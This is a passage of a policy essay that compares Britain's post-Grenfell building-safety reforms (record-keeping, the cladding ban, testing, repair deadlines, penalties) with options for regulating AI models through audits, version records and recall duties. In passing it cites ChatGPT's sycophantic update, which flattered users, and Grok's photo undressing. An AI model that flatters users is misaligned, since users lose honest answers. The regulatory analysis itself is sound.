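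Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* describes gateway three, the final approval, as a test of record-keeping. Early results suggest that many organisations will find it difficult. In the 12 weeks to 1 November, the regulator dealt with 42 applications, mostly for work on existing buildings. It approved 31 and sent back 11 that failed basic checks, for example by leaving out required safety documents. Projects the regulator inherited from inspection firms that closed are harder still, because much of the evidence it now expects is unavailable.

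Records also take time to produce, and the government is trying to avoid "excessive documentation burdens" as it revises the rules. If a record lists every door handle, readers could miss the important page about the outside wall.

The EU's AI Act has the closest equivalent. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, give it to the AI Office on request, and supply information to companies that build products on their models. The American laws focus on published frameworks and reports. None of them requires a continuous record of a finished product, from the developer's tests to the deployer's settings.

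This record-keeping requirement should be the easiest of the English reforms to transfer, and AI companies could keep the record more accurately than builders can. Software can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from all of a model's weights, and the hash changes if even one weight does. An inspector with access to a developer's servers could use it to check in minutes whether the released model is the one that was tested, whereas an inspector in Hong Kong had to cut pieces of netting from a scaffold to learn what was there.

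The weights are only part of the product, so a useful record would also list the system prompt, the classifiers, the tools the model can use and the date of every change, next to the test results for that exact combination. With this record, a buyer could have seen that Meta's highly ranked version of Llama 4 was not the one available to download. X's managers would have had to either write a risk assessment for Grok's photo editing or record that it had gone live without one.

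Most of this information can't be public, because a full description of the classifiers would help attackers and some details are trade secrets. A regulator or an independent tester could see the complete record, and customers could get a shorter one. A dishonest company could still falsify the record, as Celotex's incomplete test report shows. Automatic logs that staff cannot edit would make this harder, and an employee who left out a failed test would have to do it deliberately.

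## Independent testing, product rules and penalties: do these fixes transfer?

A complete record of a building or an AI model is useful only if somebody outside the company can read it and act on a bad result. After the Grenfell Tower fire, the British government banned combustible materials from the outside walls of tall blocks of flats. It now wants to reform product testing, set deadlines for repairing unsafe buildings and toughen the penalties for selling dangerous products, but much of this is not yet law. The police have spent nine years investigating the fire.

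| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on combustible outside walls | In force for high-rise flats since 2018 and for high-rise hotels and hostels since 2022 |
| National regulator for construction products | At work since 2021, with powers over an estimated 37% of the market |
| Safety duty covering all other products | Proposed, with a target date of late 2027 |
| Licences for testing and certification bodies | Proposed |
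| Deadlines for cladding repairs | In a bill before Parliament |
| Right to sue manufacturers under the 2022 act | In force, but no court had publicly decided a claim by February 2026 |
| Criminal charges over the Grenfell fire | Prosecutors have promised decisions before the tenth anniversary in June 2027 |

### The ban on combustible walls

Before the ban, the rules allowed combustible insulation on a tall block of flats if the complete wall had passed the BS 8414 fire test, and Celotex and Kingspan exploited this. The ban closed that route by requiring everything in the outside wall, apart from some exempt components, to reach European Class A1 or A2. Judging each material is simpler than judging a whole wall.

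The ban would have excluded both the panels and the foam used at Grenfell, as well as Arconic's fire-retardant panel, which reached only Class B. On buildings the ban covers, manufacturers no longer gain anything by hiding boards beside the temperature sensors, because a combustible product is barred even if the whole wall passes the test. The ban also excludes some safe designs. A carefully designed wall containing timber might pass a large-scale test run honestly, but builders can't use it.

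It is hard to tell how well the ban has worked. Loc (2026) reports in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* that the number of buildings on the government's list rose by 12% between January and October. Most of the increase probably comes from officials finding older buildings, because the ban did not require owners to remove existing cladding. MHCLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026), the housing ministry's plan for further reform, describes the action since 2017, including the ban, as "limited". Even with a ban, someone has to test what the contractor has put on the building, as Wang Fuk Court showed.

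### Which AI products could a government ban outright?

A flat ban suits a narrow hazard that an inspector can recognise quickly, when people have an alternative. Combustible cladding fits well because a laboratory can burn a sample to test it, and builders can buy panels and insulation that hardly burn.

The closest match in AI is the nudification tool, which the European Union banned with effect from 2 December 2026. A website built to undress people in photographs has almost no legitimate use. An inspector can check it in minutes by uploading an artificial picture, as Mantzarlis did. Ordinary image editors can still do nearly everything else people want from such a tool.

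The fit is worse for general image tools such as Grok. They break the EU rule only if the company fails to take reasonable measures against nudification, so the regulator has to decide what is reasonable. Companies can dispute that, much as builders could dispute whether a wall "adequately" resisted fire.

Enforcement is also harder than in construction. Officials can stop a shipment of panels at a port, but the owner of a banned website can move it to a new address and run it on a downloaded model. Most of the popular sites were still accessible when the ban began. Even so, a ban can make such tools harder to find and pay for, especially if app stores and payment companies cooperate.

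Bans therefore transfer to AI products built for one harmful purpose. They would not have prevented ChatGPT's flattery, because agreeing with a user is often correct and no inspector could say exactly where agreement becomes sycophancy.

### How Britain plans to reform product testing

The current rules cover only building products with an official standard or technical assessment, which MHCLG estimates make up about 37% of the market, with a possible range of 29% to 61%. For the rest, the national regulator cannot act even when it knows about a problem. Before 2021 there was hardly any enforcement, although local trading standards officers had been responsible for it since 2013. The new regulator has at least stopped the supply of certain Kingspan products.

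The planned "general safety requirement" would make the manufacturer of any product without an official standard assess the dangers of its intended and reasonably foreseeable use, then take proportionate steps to control them. The ministry aims to introduce the regulations by the end of 2026. Officials were still analysing responses to the wider proposals, according to the product regulator's page *National regulation*.

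The ministry also wants to license every British body that tests or certifies building products. Licence holders would have to act in the public interest, declare conflicts of interest and report suspected breaches, including those by their own clients. Manufacturers would have to tell a certifier about any test result that might affect a certificate. Arconic's contract with the British Board of Agrément (BBA) already required this and Arconic ignored it, so the regulator's proposed power to demand the results itself is more important.

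The Grenfell Tower Inquiry had gone further and recommended that the regulator assess products and issue certificates. The government accepted this only "in principle" and kept private certifiers, and some housing associations and community groups objected. Consultation respondents also disagreed about how to end the commercial relationship between manufacturers and certifiers, and the plan would leave much of that relationship in place.

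As a backstop, the regulator could insist on certifying a product itself if it had specific safety concerns. It would need somewhere to test the product, but Britain has so few laboratories and trained staff that regulators compete with manufacturers for testing time. The ministry plans new public testing capacity but has not decided whether to build a national facility or use existing laboratories.

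Britain would also continue to recognise assessments by EU-approved bodies without requiring them to have a British licence, so a French laboratory such as CSTB, which tested Arconic's panels, would probably remain outside the scheme.

### Who chooses AI testers, and who can silence them

AI companies have recently given outside testers much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a testing organisation, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

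The US government is also pushing for outside audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they have a common standard to audit against.

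| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | What the tester can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA certificates before Grenfell | The manufacturer | Mainly documents from the manufacturer | The BBA, which sometimes copied the manufacturer's wording |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Material within a scope agreed with each assessor | The assessors, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
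| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Probably whatever the contract allows | Probably whatever the contract allows |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. Anthropic no longer has the veto it held over METR's August review, and METR's staff have a reasonable chance of coming across a failed test that a report left out. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. At OpenAI, what assessors see depends largely on the agreed scope, so an assessor studying one kind of risk might never see a bad result about another.

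The companies still choose their testers in every case, and under the accord they presumably pay them too. METR has traditionally not charged developers for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure. But a tester that takes no fee still needs the company's permission to keep testing, and losing access to the most advanced models would badly damage its research.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor expects to earn $10 million from a developer over the next few years and will lose the contract if it reports a serious fault. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the fault comes to light and the auditor loses $50 million in other business. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of $5 million, while reporting the fault costs $10 million. If a regulator assigned the auditor and the fee did not depend on the result, the auditor would not lose income by reporting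 the fault.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a fuller system in January, before these arrangements began. Auditors with access to confidential information would check the companies' safety claims and practices. Audits would cover the whole company, including its security and its internal use of new models, because testing one model in isolation can miss dangers elsewhere.

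Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they considered the best of existing practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, which they recommend that the leading developers adopt soon, auditors see more, trust the company's statements less and look at risks across the organisation. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to the second level than the first, although access alone does not make an audit thorough.

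They propose protecting auditors' independence through disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the auditors of public companies. Britain plans a similar arrangement for building products, with its regulator overseeing UKAS, the accreditation service that the Inquiry found "too trusting".

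Some contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from an auditing requirement. That is a reason to examine the proposal's details carefully, but those organisations would also have to accept closer supervision.

Developers change AI products so often that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, a problem that barely arises in construction. The proposal would also have auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. If the BBA's certificates had worked this way, Kingspan would have lost the right to rely on the 2005 test when it changed its foam in 2006.

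Licensing and supervising testers should transfer well to AI, as long as the law also stops companies from choosing their own testers. A levy on AI developers could pay for this. Construction already has a similar levy, which Loc reports has come into force on new development to help fund repairs.

AI would also benefit from a version of the regulator's backstop power. Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute because testing there is voluntary. A backstop would let the government require a test when it had a particular concern, without having to approve every model. The shortage of expertise will limit all of this. METR already works inside two of the leading developers, and a legal requirement would create far more work than the existing testers could do properly.

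### Repairing buildings and recalling AI models

Better testing does little for people who already live behind dangerous cladding. The government's latest response is a bill introduced in October 2026 to speed up repairs. *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?* (Apps, 2026) explains that owners would have 12 months from the day it becomes law to assess their outside walls and 15 months to produce a repair plan, and would then have to do the work "as soon as possible". Financial penalties would rise to £500,000, and an owner who deliberately failed to repair a building without a reasonable excuse could go to prison for up to two years. If work stopped completely, a public body could take over. The law firm Pinsent Masons described plans for that body to recover the cost and possibly force the sale of the owner's interest in the building.

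Progress has been very slow. According to Apps, 4,732 buildings had unsafe cladding. Owners had finished work on 1,878 and had not started on 2,111. Work began on only 25 buildings in the latest quarter, and at that rate it would take about 21 years just to start work on those 2,111. The government aims to finish work on all buildings over 18 metres in its funding schemes by the end of 2029 (*Remediation acceleration plan update July 2025*, 2025).

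Apps doubts that the bill will make much difference, because stubborn owners cause only part of the delay. More than 100 court cases, worth an estimated £1.2 billion, are about who should pay for defects. An owner may want the building to meet all the regulations while the developer offers only to remove dangers to life, and the two sides' fire engineers can read the official guidance differently. Specialist contractors are also scarce. Lawyers make a similar assessment in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist*, though they expect the bill to make it easier to recover costs. Deadlines could still help in buildings where the owner has the money and refuses to act.

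AI developers can often make repairs much faster, but only while they control the model.

| | Unsafe building | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make the repair | The owner, with contractors and sometimes a regulator's approval | The developer | Each person or company with a copy |
| Time needed | Often years | Hours or days to restore an older version | No limit, since some copies will never change |
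| What happens meanwhile | Residents often stay in the building | The developer can switch the model off | People can go on using the faulty version |
| Main difficulty | Agreeing who pays and what counts as safe | Noticing the fault and correcting it without causing another | Finding the copies |

A legal duty to repair would be easy to apply to a hosted model. OpenAI quickly returned ChatGPT to an earlier version, which suggests that a regulator could reasonably set a deadline of days. Switching off a model is also easier than closing a building, because residents need somewhere to live. It may disrupt companies that have built products on the model, but they can usually move to an older version or a competitor.

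A company that can reverse a mistake quickly may test less and let its users find the faults. OpenAI's April 2025 update reached a huge number of people before the company withdrew it. A duty to repair should come with a duty to look for problems, just as the bill requires owners to assess their walls before planning the work.

Downloaded weights are much harder to repair. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, copies of the original remain in use, and penalizing the developer would not recall them.

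But the cladding bill places the duty on whoever controls the building now, even if somebody else caused the defect. The same principle could apply to open-weight models. A law could require a company that hosts one for public use to fix a known fault or stop offering the model, and could require cloud providers to act if the company refused. Such a law would cover many nudification sites and commercial chatbots, but not a person running a model at home. For the most dangerous abilities, such as serious help with biological weapons, even a few private copies may be too many, so the checks have to come before release.

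### Nine years without a charge

On 30 September 2026 the police said they had given prosecutors their full files on the Grenfell fire. The possible offences include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). The files cover 54 individuals and 20 companies and organisations, according to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) reports that these include Kensington and Chelsea council and the housing ministry. The ministry, which is now proposing tougher penalties for manufacturers, may therefore face charges itself.

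None of these people or organisations has been charged, and prosecutors may decide not to charge many of them. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* expect difficulties because there are many possible defendants and the chains of responsibility are complicated. If each firm believed that another was checking the cladding, it is hard to prove that any one person was grossly negligent. Arconic's and Kingspan's emails may make it easier to prove that somebody knowingly misled customers.

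Civil claims have been slow as well. The Building Safety Act 2022 lets people seek compensation from the manufacturer of a defective or mis-sold product even if they had no contract with it. By February 2026 no court had publicly decided such a claim. The reasons people give, according to MHCLG, include high costs, missing old documents, demanding standards of proof and doubts about who can sue.

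Someone harmed by an AI product could face the same problems. The women whose photographs Grok altered had no say in how xAI built it, and some may never have used it. To win a claim over a missing safeguard, a victim may need to know which model version was running and which filters were on. The developer holds those records, so a duty to keep them would help victims as well as inspectors.

### Can late penalties deter anyone?

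A penalty deters a company only if the company takes it into account when it makes the decision. A simple way to estimate its value at that moment is:

expected cost today = p × F / (1 + r)ᵗ

The expected cost of a fine in today's money is pF/(1 + r)^t, where p is the chance of punishment, F is the fine, t is the number of years until the company pays, and r is its yearly discount rate. Suppose a company with a discount rate of 8% could save £3 million by leaving out a safeguard, but faces a 10% chance of a £50 million fine in ten years. The expected cost of that fine is about £2.3 million today, less than the saving. An 80% chance of a £5 million fine in one year has an expected cost of about £3.7 million, so a fine one-tenth as large would deter the company more.

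Real managers don't calculate this precisely, and some will fear a scandal or prison more than any fine. But research on crime generally finds that the likelihood of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment, although much of it concerns individuals rather than companies. Delay also weakens a fine on a company, because the managers who made the decision may have left before the company pays.

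Several of the ministry's proposals respond to this. The regulator could impose civil fines without going to court, which should be faster. Individuals could be liable for a company's offence if they consented to it or their negligence led to it. Courts could imprison them for up to two years and ban them from running companies for up to 15 years. These penalties would still apply if a manager changed jobs, but prosecutors would have to show who decided what. Naming an executive to sign each AI release would make that much easier.

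Penalties for AI companies vary widely. The largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, only 0.2% of the revenue at which the law's main duties begin to apply to a developer, so a company could treat it as a minor expense. The daily penalty in the Amsterdam court's order against Grok is better designed because a company can foresee it and stop it by complying, although the cap on the total limits the pressure on a very rich company. The American states' cases against OpenAI could lead to larger sums, but probably long after the model in question is no longer in use.

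Harsh penalties can also discourage companies from admitting mistakes. OpenAI published an unflattering account of its sycophantic update, and Anthropic has disclosed mistakes in its own testing. If every admission led to a prosecution, lawyers would advise both companies to write less down. People who responded to the British proposals asked the government to focus on deliberate misconduct rather than honest mistakes.

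For AI, criminal punishment is therefore best justified for hiding or falsifying safety results. A court would need to decide only whether somebody knowingly concealed a failed test from a person entitled to see it, not how safe the model should have been. Such an offence would have covered Celotex's hidden boards and Arconic's missing cassette result. To make punishment likely, the law would also have to protect employees who report what they know. Britain does not yet protect staff who report their own company to the product regulator, and in February the ministry was still asking whether they needed protection.
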